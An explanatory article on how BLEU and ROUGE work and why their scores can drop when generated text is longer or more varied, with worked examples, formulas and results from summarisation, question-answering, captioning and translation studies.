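# Why BLEU and ROUGE scores can fall when generated text becomes longer and more varied

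## What do BLEU and ROUGE measure, and what were they built for?

BLEU and ROUGE are overlap metrics, formulas that score a computer-written text by counting the words and phrases it shares with a text that a person wrote in advance. A team at IBM presented BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in July 2002 for machine translation. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) applies a similar idea to summaries. Both had become standards by 2010. Reiter (2026) recalls in *NLG Evaluation* that the field expected a paper on translation to report BLEU and a paper on summarisation to report ROUGE.

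BLEU and ROUGE are still widely used. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used an automatic metric. BLEU and ROUGE were among the primary ones, and 81.5% of the translation papers reported BLEU.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues designed BLEU to reduce the cost of evaluating machine translation. Human evaluation could take weeks or months, and the work could not be reused for the next version of a system. Developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes to keep. *BLEU* therefore presents the metric as an "automated understudy" to skilled human judges, for use when evaluation needs to be quick or frequent.

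### Precision, recall and F1 on one pair of sentences

The reference is the text written in advance. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a unigram is one word and a bigram is two. Ganesan's *What is ROUGE and how it works for evaluation of summaries?* gives a short example in which the system's output is "the cat was found under the bed" and the reference is "the cat was under the bed".

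Six of the seven words in the output, all except "found", also occur in the reference. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, so unigram precision is 6/7, or about 0.86. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. All six words of the reference do, so unigram recall is 6/6, or 1.

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The harmonic mean lies nearer to the lower of the two figures, so a text cannot reach a high F1 on recall alone or on precision alone. If m is the number of shared words, c the length of the output and r the length of the reference, the expression simplifies to

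F1 = 2m / (c + r)

which gives 12/13, or 0.92, for the cat.

| n | Shared n-grams | In output | In reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two sentences mean almost the same thing, but agreement falls quickly as n grows. The one extra word, "found", is in the middle of the output, so every four-word sequence includes it and none matches the other sentence.

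### BLEU step by step

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's words that also occur in a reference, and corrects it for repetition. Without the correction, a system could reach perfect precision by repeating one common word. Papineni and colleagues give the example of an output that repeats "the" seven times, scored against the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven words occur in a reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU instead counts a word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it appears most often. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so the corrected precision is 2/7. BLEU limits the counts of longer n-grams in the same way.

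The next step is pooling. BLEU is a score for a whole test set, and it is not an average of sentence scores. The evaluator adds up the clipped matches from every sentence and divides once, at the end:

p<sub>n</sub> = clipped n-gram matches in all outputs / all n-grams in all outputs

Pooling matters because many good sentences share no run of four words with their reference. The sentence about the cat would score zero if it were the entire test set, but in a set of hundreds it just adds no four-word matches to the count.

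This yields four precisions, for n = 1 to 4, and BLEU takes their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision drops roughly exponentially as n rises, so a plain average would mostly reflect the single words. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, works through a real 18-token translation (counting punctuation) of a sentence about a prisoner's flight to Miami. The translation matches its four references on 15 of 18 unigrams (0.83), 10 of 17 bigrams (0.59), 5 of 16 trigrams (0.31) and 3 of 15 4-grams (0.20). The geometric mean of these precisions is about 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the plain average. Papineni and colleagues chose four as the upper limit because it gave the best correlation with their English-speaking judges, though limits of three and five did about as well.

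Precision alone leaves a loophole for very short texts. The output "of the" has perfect unigram and bigram precision against a set of references whose shortest member runs to sixteen words. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. Let c now be the total length of all the outputs, and r the total length of the references, taking for each output the reference closest to it in length. Then

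BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e<sup>1 − r/c</sup> if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

An output 10% shorter than the reference keeps about 89% of its score, and one half as long as the reference keeps 37%. The Miami sentence is as long as one of its references, so its BLEU score stays at 0.42.

Papineni and colleagues decided against adding recall, the more familiar remedy, because BLEU allows several references per sentence, and different translators choose different words. If three references read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls the most words from the set but is plainly worse than "I always do". Callison-Burch and colleagues call the brevity penalty a stop-gap for recall, which BLEU cannot calculate.

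BLEU has no counterpart to the brevity penalty for outputs that are too long. Papineni and colleagues reasoned that such outputs are "already penalized by the modified n-gram precision measure", since words without a match lower precision, so "there is no need to penalize them again". How much BLEU penalizes extra length therefore depends entirely on how many of the extra words match a reference.

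The original evidence for BLEU came from five English translations of about 500 Chinese sentences, three by commercial translation systems and two by people. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the human judges did. On a sample of 250 translations, its correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for ten native English speakers and 0.96 for ten native Chinese speakers. These correlations are high, but they come from only five points, and the two human translators scored far above the machines (0.19 and 0.26, against 0.09 for the best system). Much of the correlation probably reflects that gap. BLEU also correctly ordered the two machine systems closest in quality, which was a harder test.

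A good translation can score far below BLEU's maximum of 1. The better of the two human translators, a native English speaker, scored only 0.26 against two references, because competent translators seldom choose the same words. Many papers multiply BLEU scores by 100, so 0.26 becomes 26.

### ROUGE, and the move from recall to F1

Summarisation researchers first tried to borrow BLEU as it stood. Lin and Hovy, in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics*, found that the direct application did not always give good results, while a simple count of the unigrams that two summaries share correlated surprisingly well with human evaluations. ROUGE grew out of this line of work. With one reference, its basic form is

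ROUGE-N = shared n-grams / all n-grams in the reference

This is recall, and for the sentence about the cat it is 1 for ROUGE-1 and 0.8 for ROUGE-2. A third variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Recall suits summarization because a reference summary contains what a person thought worth keeping from the article, and the score measures how much of that the system also kept.

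A system could score well on recall by copying out the whole article, so evaluators fixed the length of summaries. According to *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019), developers of news summarisers between 2000 and 2015 tested them at a length set in advance, probably following DUC, a series of shared evaluations. DUC's official measure for very short summaries was recall at 75 bytes, roughly the length of a headline. When every summary has the same number of words, precision and recall differ only by a constant factor, and no system gains by writing more.

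Neural networks disrupted this arrangement because they can learn when to end a summary. To take part in the DUC comparison, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, had to block their model's end-of-summary signal and force it to produce exactly 30 words every time. For their other experiments, they looked for a measure that would let the model determine the length. Recall at a fixed length was unattractive because the limit varied between collections of texts, which made results hard to compare. Recall without a limit, they wrote, "unfairly favors longer summaries". F1 on the full text seemed to solve both problems, since it imposes no limit and can still lower the score of a summary that is too long.

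ROUGE-1 F1 is 2m / (c + r), the formula from the earlier example, with repeated words clipped as in BLEU. Every added word increases c, the length of the output, but only a matching word increases m.

*SummaRuNNer* (2016) describes a neural system that selects whole sentences from an article, and uses the same measure to compare it with systems that write their own sentences. The paper also reports that SummaRuNNer tended towards high recall and lower precision because it always returned its top three sentences. Adjusting the length might have raised its F1 without making it better at finding the important sentences.

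Sun and colleagues observe that the rest of the neural summarisation literature adopted F1 "without further discussion". Evaluation organisers had previously set one length for every system, but under F1 each system sets its own, and the choice affects its score. Systems had little room to vary in length on headlines, where the models of Nallapati and colleagues averaged about 8 words and the references 8.7. The same team also introduced a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles whose reference summaries average 53 words, and system summaries could differ much more in length on these.

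### What the scores take for granted

Papineni and colleagues' central idea is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Neither BLEU nor ROUGE measures meaning or compares the text with its source. Judging quality by closeness to a human translation was a reasonable simplification in 2002, because machine translations were so much worse that bringing them closer to the human version nearly always improved them. Reiter points out that this reasoning fails once a system may write better than the person who wrote the reference. A difference from the reference can then be a fault or an improvement, and an overlap metric can't distinguish the two.

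The metrics also rely on averaging. A translation that reads "East Asian economy" loses most of its longer matches if every reference has "economy of East Asia". Papineni and colleagues knew this and did not expect BLEU to agree with people on single sentences. They argued that such mismatches average out over a large test set if the references come from several translators with different styles and the metric treats all systems alike. Many later datasets supply only one reference per text, as Yang and colleagues note, so the first condition often fails.

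Matches lost to harmless rewording also cancel out only if the systems resemble one another. If two systems lose these matches at the same rate, the difference between their scores can still reflect quality, but if one rewords more often, part of the difference reflects its style. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore approve of using BLEU to track gradual changes to a single system or to compare systems built on similar methods, but warn against using it to compare systems whose methods differ radically. The same problem can arise within a single system even when its method hasn't changed. A language model picks each next word from a range of candidates, and raising its temperature setting makes those picks more random. The same model may phrase its answers quite differently at a higher temperature, which would make its old and new scores harder to compare.

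BLEU and ROUGE are proxies for quality, meaning that people measure or optimise them in place of quality itself. Newer proxies don't count words. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score outputs, and developers can use those scores to train another system. An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers ask to rate or compare outputs. Yang and colleagues found such judges in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Goodhart's law, which applies to both old and new proxies, says that a measure tends to become a less reliable guide to a goal once people start optimising for the measure itself.

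## Why does a longer text score lower?

Whether a longer text scores lower depends on what share of the added words match the reference. The break-even match rate is the share that leaves the score unchanged. Once the output is as long as the reference, this rate is higher for BLEU than for ROUGE-1 F1. When the output is shorter than the reference, BLEU can rise even if none of the added words match.

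### The break-even match rate

Let c again be the number of words in the output, r the number in the reference and m the number they share, so that ROUGE-1 F1 is 2m / (c + r). If a system adds k words and a share q of them match, the score becomes

2(m + qk) / (c + r + k)

The addition contributes 2qk to the top of the fraction and k to the bottom. Such an addition raises a fraction only if the added part, here 2qk / k or simply 2q, is larger than the fraction was before. F1 therefore rises only if

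q > F1 / 2

At an F1 of 0.40, one added word in five has to match to keep the score level.

By the same reasoning, added words raise unigram precision, m / c, only if q > m / c, because precision is the average match rate of the words in the output. The threshold for F1 is lower because its denominator also includes the r words of the reference, a number that doesn't change with the length of the output. When the output and the reference are equally long, precision and F1 are equal, so added words have to match twice as often to keep precision level as to keep F1 level. In general, the match rate needed for precision is 1 + r/c times the rate needed for F1, or 1.5 times for an output twice as long as the reference.

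When the generated text is longer than the reference, the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU depends only on its four n-gram precisions. A small addition raises BLEU only if the ratio of its match rate to the existing precision, averaged over the four n-gram lengths, is greater than about 1. If the new text shares single words with the reference but no runs of two or more words, its unigram match rate must be about four times the existing unigram precision to keep BLEU from falling. That is impossible when the existing precision is above 0.25, so scattered single-word matches are seldom enough to maintain BLEU.

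Take a reference of 20 words and an output that grows from 20 words to 40:

| Output length | Matched words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Four of the 20 added words matched the reference, a rate of 0.20. F1 would have stayed the same with 6 matches (a rate of 0.30), and precision with 12 (0.60). The longer text therefore has lower F1 and precision, even though it covers more of the reference and so has higher recall.

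No choice of words could have kept precision at 0.60. The first 20 words had already matched 12 of the 20 in the reference, so only 8 were left to match. F1 could have stayed level only if the new words had included 6 of those 8.

### Outputs shorter than the reference

Below the reference length, BLEU behaves quite differently. Consider a version that uses only single words, so that the score is e<sup>1 − r/c</sup> × m/c. Its natural logarithm is

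1 − r/c + ln m − ln c

Adding an unmatched word leaves m unchanged. It raises the brevity penalty term, −r/c, by about r/c² and lowers the precision term, −ln c, by about 1/c. The gain is larger than the loss whenever c is smaller than r, so the score rises with each such word until the output is as long as the reference.

The next table shows an output that matches 9 words of a 20-word reference and then grows by words that match nothing.

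| Output length | Precision | Brevity penalty | Precision × penalty | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Adding eight useless words raises the BLEU-style score from 0.39 to 0.45, while F1 falls with the first added word. When the score uses all four n-gram lengths, it stops rising slightly earlier, at about 18 words of output for a 20-word reference. This is because a sentence contains fewer four-word sequences than words, so each added word lowers the share of matching four-word sequences more than the share of matching words.

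In machine translation, output that is shorter than the reference can score much lower on BLEU. A translation system keeps several candidate translations as it searches for the best one, and the number it keeps is the beam size. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) compares beams of 10 and 1,000 for a Russian–English system. With the larger beam, BLEU was more than 20 points lower over the whole test set, but less than 2 points lower on sentences of up to ten words. The paper attributes the drop to translations that were too short, and the problem nearly disappeared when the system corrected for length. The lower scores were probably deserved, since a translation that stops early usually leaves something out.

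### Score ceilings for long outputs

An output much longer than its reference cannot have high unigram precision or F1, even if it contains every word of the reference. With only one reference, clipping prevents the number of matched words m from exceeding the reference length r. When the output length c is greater than r, precision is therefore at most r/c and F1 is at most 2r / (c + r).

| Output length relative to the reference | Highest unigram precision | Highest ROUGE-1 F1 |
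|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 times | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 times | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.18 |

In *One Reference or Many?* (2026), a language model that had not been trained to caption images wrote captions averaging 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), while captions by people averaged 14. A 128-token caption that contained all of a 14-token reference would have a unigram precision of 0.11 and an F1 of 0.20. After training on individual human captions, the model wrote about 12 tokens, so its length no longer limited its scores in this way. This change in length alone could raise its scores considerably, even if the model got no better at recognising what was in the picture.

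References are even shorter in question answering. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the common practice of treating an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 reaches 0.3. In one example, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813", and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the answer's twelve words matches the reference, so its F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and it counts as wrong. Any answer of six or more words fails this test when the reference is a single word.

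The study also reports that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether they were right or wrong. The ceiling explains much of this, because a 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words, and references in these datasets are usually far shorter.

The form of an answer can strongly affect its ROUGE score. Researchers gave the model Mistral questions from real Google searches, either with no examples or with five examples of short answers. Adding the examples raised its accuracy from 7.8% to 20.9% when answers were graded by a ROUGE threshold, but lowered it slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%, when an LLM graded them. Wrong answers in this study also tended to be longer than right ones, so a measure that gives long answers lower scores will catch some real errors, though because of their length rather than their content.

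In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) measured the length of answers from 12 language models on five question-answering datasets. On one set of Google questions, the target answers averaged 27 tokens and GPT-4o mini's averaged 142, which limits F1 to about 0.32. Telling models to give only the minimal answer shortened their responses by up to 88% and improved ROUGE-L F1, which they used as a measure of quality. Part of that improvement is arithmetic, because deleting words that don't match the target raises F1 even if the answer is no more accurate. But not all of the deleted text was useful. When two of the researchers annotated 500 responses, they classed about 42% of the text as the core answer, 21% as helpful additional information and 18% as irrelevant.

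### News summaries at different lengths

The break-even rate gives the threshold, but only an experiment can show how often added words match. Sun and colleagues varied the length of summaries from four systems on the CNN/Daily Mail test set. The lead system took sentences from the start of the article, another picked sentences at random, and TextRank chose the sentences most central to the article. The fourth, Pointer-Generator, was a neural model that could copy words from the article or produce its own. The first three produced summaries of 50 to 300 words, but limited computing power kept the neural model to about 150.

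As summaries got longer, recall rose for every system, including random selection, and precision fell. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined gradually. Beyond about 100 words, no system scored higher than it had with shorter summaries. The curves for ROUGE-2 had the same shape.

The references in this test set average 55 words, so F1 could keep rising until a summary was nearly twice as long as its reference. Adding words raises F1 as long as their match rate is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.30, that threshold is three words in twenty, and another sentence from the same article can easily exceed it. As a summary grows, it uses up the words in the reference and new matches become harder to find. F1 peaks when the match rate of the added words falls to the threshold.

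Greater length can raise F1 without any skill. The random system's F1 rose from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85, a gain of five points on the usual scale of 0 to 100. With a 55-word reference, these scores imply roughly 12 matched words in the shorter summary and 21 in the longer one. About one in five of the added words therefore matched, when about one in seven or eight would have been enough to raise F1. Many of the matches were presumably common words such as "the" and "of". By the same estimate, unigram precision fell from 0.28 to 0.24 even as the added sentences raised F1. The estimate is rough because it treats averages as though they described one typical summary.

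This mattered for published comparisons. Sun and colleagues retested 16 systems whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words, all within the range where F1 rises with length. They divided each system's F1 by that of a random system writing equally long summaries. A result of 1.40 means that a system scored 40% higher than random selection. Here are seven of the 16:

| System | Average words | F1 | Random F1 at that length | Ratio |
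|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up model (Transformer version) | 53 | 0.410 | 0.266 | 1.54 |
| Neural extractor with compression | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.47 |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.40 |
| Neural extractor without compression | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.38 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.35 |
| TextRank, 50-word limit | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.33 |
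| TextRank, 70-word limit | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.26 |

The neural extractor selects sentences from the article, and a second version also shortens them. Shortening lowers the plain F1 score from 0.409 to 0.362, which suggests that it does harm. After the correction, the shortened version moves from near the bottom of the 16 to third place. The baseline, which uses the article's first three sentences, falls from fourth place to eleventh. Many neural systems had scored below it on F1, but it also produced the longest summaries in the comparison. One of those systems, a Pointer-Generator with a "coverage" mechanism to prevent repetition, now ranks above it.

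Some conclusions still held. The two versions of the bottom-up model, which first identifies the parts of an article worth copying, kept the top two places on both measures. The extractor without compression also still scored higher than the article's first three sentences. The two were almost the same length, so its advantage had little to do with writing more.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by a random score could favour short summaries, because random selection scores poorly at short lengths. Across the 16 systems, however, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.50 for plain F1 to 0.21 for the corrected score, which suggests that the correction did not simply replace a preference for long summaries with one for short ones. They also compared lead summaries with the references using five methods that represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Similarity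 again rose up to about 100 words and then levelled off or dropped slightly, so the effect isn't confined to metrics that count words.

Human ratings also changed with length. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated summaries of 60 articles from a news dataset called Newsroom. Across six systems, the correlation between average length and informativeness was 0.96. With only six systems this could have been a coincidence of which ones wrote more, so the researchers ran a second test with the lead system alone at four length limits:

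| Length limit | Average words | Informativeness (1–7) | Verbosity (1–7, higher is less verbose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 70 | 53 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 90 | 75 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 110 | 93 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

Informativeness ratings rose with each increase in length, while verbosity ratings showed no clear pattern. The rise in informativeness was almost inevitable, because raters judged how well a summary captured the key points, and a longer lead summary generally contains the shorter one plus another sentence or two. All four lengths were also within the range where F1 was still rising on CNN/Daily Mail, so the test doesn't show whether ratings would have kept rising at lengths where F1 falls.

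### Headlines, and systems with equal scores

Headlines show the same pattern with far fewer words. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (Schumann, Mou and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset in which the task is to turn the first sentence of a news article, about 30 words long, into a headline of about 8. The paper tested a simple method that keeps the first n words of the sentence. Its ROUGE-1 F1 score peaked at about 18 words, more than twice the length of a typical reference, and was 4.2 points higher there than at 8 words.

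At 18 words, the best-scoring version is more than half as long as the average source sentence, so it barely summarises the source. The score ceiling did little to discourage this length, since an 18-word output can still reach 0.62 against an 8-word reference, and the best supervised system at the time scored 0.39. At the low scores typical of this task, few added words need to match the reference to keep the score from falling. With an F1 of 0.24, only 12 in every 100 must match.

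Published systems for this dataset produced headlines averaging from 9 to 15 words, so some had an advantage unrelated to how well they chose words. Schumann and colleagues recommend reporting average length and comparing only systems in the same length bracket. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) similarly keeps only articles whose human summaries have 95 to 105 words and asks language models to write 100 words. It argues that a long text could otherwise inflate its score by duplicating parts of the reference. Clipping already prevents this inflation, but equal lengths still remove the advantages and penalties described above.

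Systems can also score about the same when their summaries differ in length. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 more recent systems on CNN/Daily Mail, all of which wrote summaries longer than the references on average. GSum's summaries averaged 77.6 words, 40% more than GLOBAL's 55.5, but the two systems' ROUGE-1 F1 scores were 45.5 and 45.2.

The F1 scores tied because the longer summaries added matches at close to the break-even rate. The averages imply that GSum's summaries matched about 30 words of the reference and GLOBAL's about 25. GSum's 22 extra words therefore added about 5 matches, a rate of 0.24, compared with the roughly 0.23 needed to keep F1 level. The longer summaries gained roughly nine points of recall and lost six of precision, which left F1 almost unchanged.

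Liu and colleagues also divided each reference summary into single facts and asked annotators which of those facts the systems' summaries contained. GSum's summaries contained 44% of the facts and GLOBAL's 36%. Readers might choose GSum for fuller coverage or GLOBAL for the main facts in as few words as possible, but F1 doesn't help them decide. The researchers therefore recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

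### Where the score starts to fall

The effect of extra length therefore depends on how long the output already is compared with its reference, and the length at which scores start to fall differs between the metrics. BLEU can gain from almost any extra words until the output is about as long as the reference. After that, it falls unless the new words match at least as well as the old ones. F1 has no such threshold at the reference length. It falls immediately if the added words match nothing, but when real sentences from the source were added, it rose until the output was nearly twice as long as the reference for news summaries and slightly more than twice as long for headlines.

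An average over several datasets can hide the effect of length. Janakiraman and Ghoraani (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization*, tested 17 language models on seven datasets at lengths of 50, 100 and 150 tokens. Average ROUGE-1 F1 barely changed, at 0.241, 0.250 and 0.249. But the datasets range from news articles with one-sentence references to medical papers with full abstracts as references. A 150-token summary is far too long to match a single sentence and may be too short to match an abstract. The flat average could therefore combine falling scores on some datasets with rising scores on others, though the study doesn't report F1 by length for each dataset.

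Its other measures moved in opposite directions as the summaries got longer. An LLM judge's overall rating rose from 4.28 to 4.47 and then 4.51 out of 5, while an automatic measure of whether the source supports the summary fell from 0.486 to 0.290 and then 0.281. The samples were small, with 30 documents per dataset and ratings for only 10 of them in each configuration. Still, the large drop in measured source support is a reason not to assume that a longer text is better when an overlap metric doesn't score it higher.

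If outputs stay close to the length of their references, length should matter much less. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to answer 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit in under 50 words. The models' average answer lengths ranged from 12 to 33 words, and the human replies used as references averaged 19. The researchers scored each answer against every reply to the question, typically 14, and kept the highest score for BLEU and ROUGE. Within each model, length explained little of the variation in scores, with a median of about 7% across 21 measures. Having several references per question probably also reduced the effect of length, because a long answer could be compared with a long reply.

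The five models' scores on BLEU-1, which uses only single words, varied by just 1.5 points, but their ROUGE-L scores differed more. The two models with the shortest answers (12 and 15 words) scored 21.1 and 21.8 on ROUGE-L, while the three that averaged 27 to 33 words scored between 16.7 and 18.1. The two models with short answers also had the highest BLEU-4 scores. Because the models differ in much besides length, this comparison cannot establish the cause, but the pattern matches what the arithmetic predicts when some answers are shorter than a 19-word reference and others are longer.

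## Why does more varied text score lower?

Most sentences have several good wordings, and a reference usually contains only one of them. A system that always uses the most common wording therefore matches its references more often than a system that varies its wording, even if every wording is equally good.

"Varied" can mean two things. Lexical diversity is how varied the words are within a text or a set of texts. Diversity across outputs is how much a system's answers to the same input differ. A system can have one without the other. For example, a translation system may use a rich vocabulary but always return the same translation of a given sentence, and a captioning system may describe one photo in ten different ways using only common words.

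### Distinct-n and Self-BLEU

A common measure of lexical diversity is distinct-n. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) defines it as

distinct-n = different n-grams in all outputs / words in all outputs

A chatbot that answers two questions with "I don't know" has used three different words out of six, so its distinct-1 is 0.5. After a hundred such answers it is 0.01.

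For diversity across outputs, researchers often use Self-BLEU, which comes from *Texygen* (2018), a toolkit for testing text generators. The evaluator scores each output with BLEU, using all the other outputs as its references, and averages the results. In the notation of *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), for a set of outputs S,

Self-BLEU(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ BLEU(s, S without s)

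where the sum runs over every output s. A lower value means more varied outputs. The value also depends on how many outputs the evaluator generates, because each one is an extra reference for the rest. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) settled on 1,000 sentences, noting that the original work left its own number unclear.

Self-BLEU can also miss differences in variety. In *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation*, Shen, Ott and colleagues (2019) imagine a sentence with two valid translations. One system returns the same translation four times, and another returns each translation twice. Both get a Self-BLEU of 100, because every output has an exact copy in its set. Shen and colleagues therefore use Pairwise-BLEU, which compares outputs two at a time and is lower for the system that used both translations.

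### How one synonym spreads through the n-grams

If a 20-word sentence differs from its reference by only one synonym in the middle, it matches 19 of 20 words, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.95. BLEU falls further because it also counts matching longer n-grams, and several of these contain the changed word.

| n | n-grams in the output | Containing the synonym | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
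| 2 | 19 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 17 | 4 | 0.76 |

The geometric mean of the four precisions is about 0.86. With more synonyms, spaced at least four words apart, the gap between the metrics widens quickly:

| Synonyms | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Synonyms lower BLEU less when they are next to each other because they change some of the same n-grams. Two changed words side by side in the middle of the sentence leave BLEU at 0.80, compared with 0.71 when they are far apart. Scattered word changes can therefore lower BLEU more than completely rewriting a single phrase.

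In an image captioning example from *Describing like Humans* (Wang and Chan, 2019), the reference is "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field". Changing "group" to "couple", "people" to "boys" and "football" to "soccer" produces a caption that scores 0.75 on ROUGE but only 0.39 on BLEU.

### Why one best answer beats several good ones

Suppose a system gives answer y to some input with probability p(y), and the metric gives that answer a score of s(y). Over many runs, the average score is

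E = Σ p(y) × s(y)

A system's expected score is the average of s(y), the score of each answer y, weighted by how often the system gives that answer. This average cannot exceed the highest s(y), and the system reaches that maximum by always giving the highest-scoring answer. If it sometimes gives a different answer, the average falls, or stays the same if the two answers tie, so variety can never raise it above the maximum. The argument also holds when nobody knows in advance which reference the evaluator will use. In that case, s(y) is the answer's average score over all the references a person might have written.

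Imagine that an input has three valid wordings, and that human writers choose them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An output scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. A system that always chooses the commonest wording matches half the time. A system that chooses as people do matches with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

The more varied system loses 12 points even though every text it writes is valid. The loss is smaller if the wordings overlap. If two different wordings score 0.5 against each other, the averages become 0.75 and 0.69, a loss of 6 points.

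Temperature moves a system between these two cases. Setting the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Language models do this one word at a time, but applying it to the three whole wordings shows the effect:

| Temperature | Share of outputs with the commonest wording | Share that match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
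| 0.5 | 66% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 42% | 36% |

The argument holds exactly for ROUGE because evaluators average it over outputs. Small exceptions are possible for BLEU, which is computed from counts pooled across outputs. A mixture of two wordings can score slightly higher than either alone if one shares many single words with the references and the other shares fewer words but longer sequences.

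The lower score for varied text also depends on scoring each output alone. Suppose each system gives two answers and the evaluator counts only the better one. A system that always chooses the most common wording still matches 50% of the time, because its second answer repeats the first. A system that draws both answers independently from the human distribution matches at least once 60% of the time. The more varied system now scores higher, although it still produces the same wordings with the same probabilities.

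### Human text that scores below machine text

Human writers also differ in which valid wording they choose. In the three-wordings example, one person's text matches another's 38% of the time, while a system that always picks the most common wording matches a person's text 50% of the time, so the system scores higher than people even though it writes no better.

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, compared human and machine text on datasets with several references per item. They scored each set of human texts against the remaining sets, and scored the system's output against those same groups of references so that human and machine text had the same number of references to match.

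| Task | Human texts per item | Human BLEU | System BLEU | Human ROUGE-L | System ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 4 | 38.2 | 41.8 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| English image captions | 5 | 19.5 | 30.3 | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| English video captions | 10 | 24.1 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 51.4 |
| Chinese video captions | 10 | 17.3 | 25.3 | 45.8 | 50.8 |

The gaps are smallest for translation, probably because a source sentence restricts the choice of words more than a picture does. Differences in length could also contribute to the gaps.

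Caglayan and colleagues looked for the one training sentence that would earn the highest BLEU if a system returned it for every test item. On a video dataset with up to 41 captions per video, that sentence was "A man is playing", which scored 30.6, compared with 47.9 for a strong captioning model. On image captions, the best single sentence scored only 9.1, compared with 34.4 for a strong model. A real system could not find its sentence this way because the search used the test references, but common phrases can still earn a good part of a BLEU score on some datasets.

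Captioning researchers had noticed the problem earlier. *Towards Diverse and Natural Image Descriptions via a Conditional GAN* (Dai, Fidler and colleagues, 2017) shows two human captions of the same tennis photo. "A man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court" scores 0.99 on BLEU-3, while "a man getting ready to serve a tennis ball" scores 0.01.

Dai and colleagues found that BLEU ranked two captioning models and human caption writers in the reverse of the order that people did. One was a standard model. The other was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates text and a second is trained to distinguish it from human text, so the first learns to produce text that could pass as human. On the COCO image dataset, BLEU-4 was 0.299 for the standard model, 0.207 for the more varied GAN and 0.192 for human captions. Thirty people then made about 3,000 choices between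 pairs of captions. They preferred the GAN's caption to the standard model's in 61% of cases. Against human captions, they chose the GAN's about 24% of the time and the standard model's 9%.

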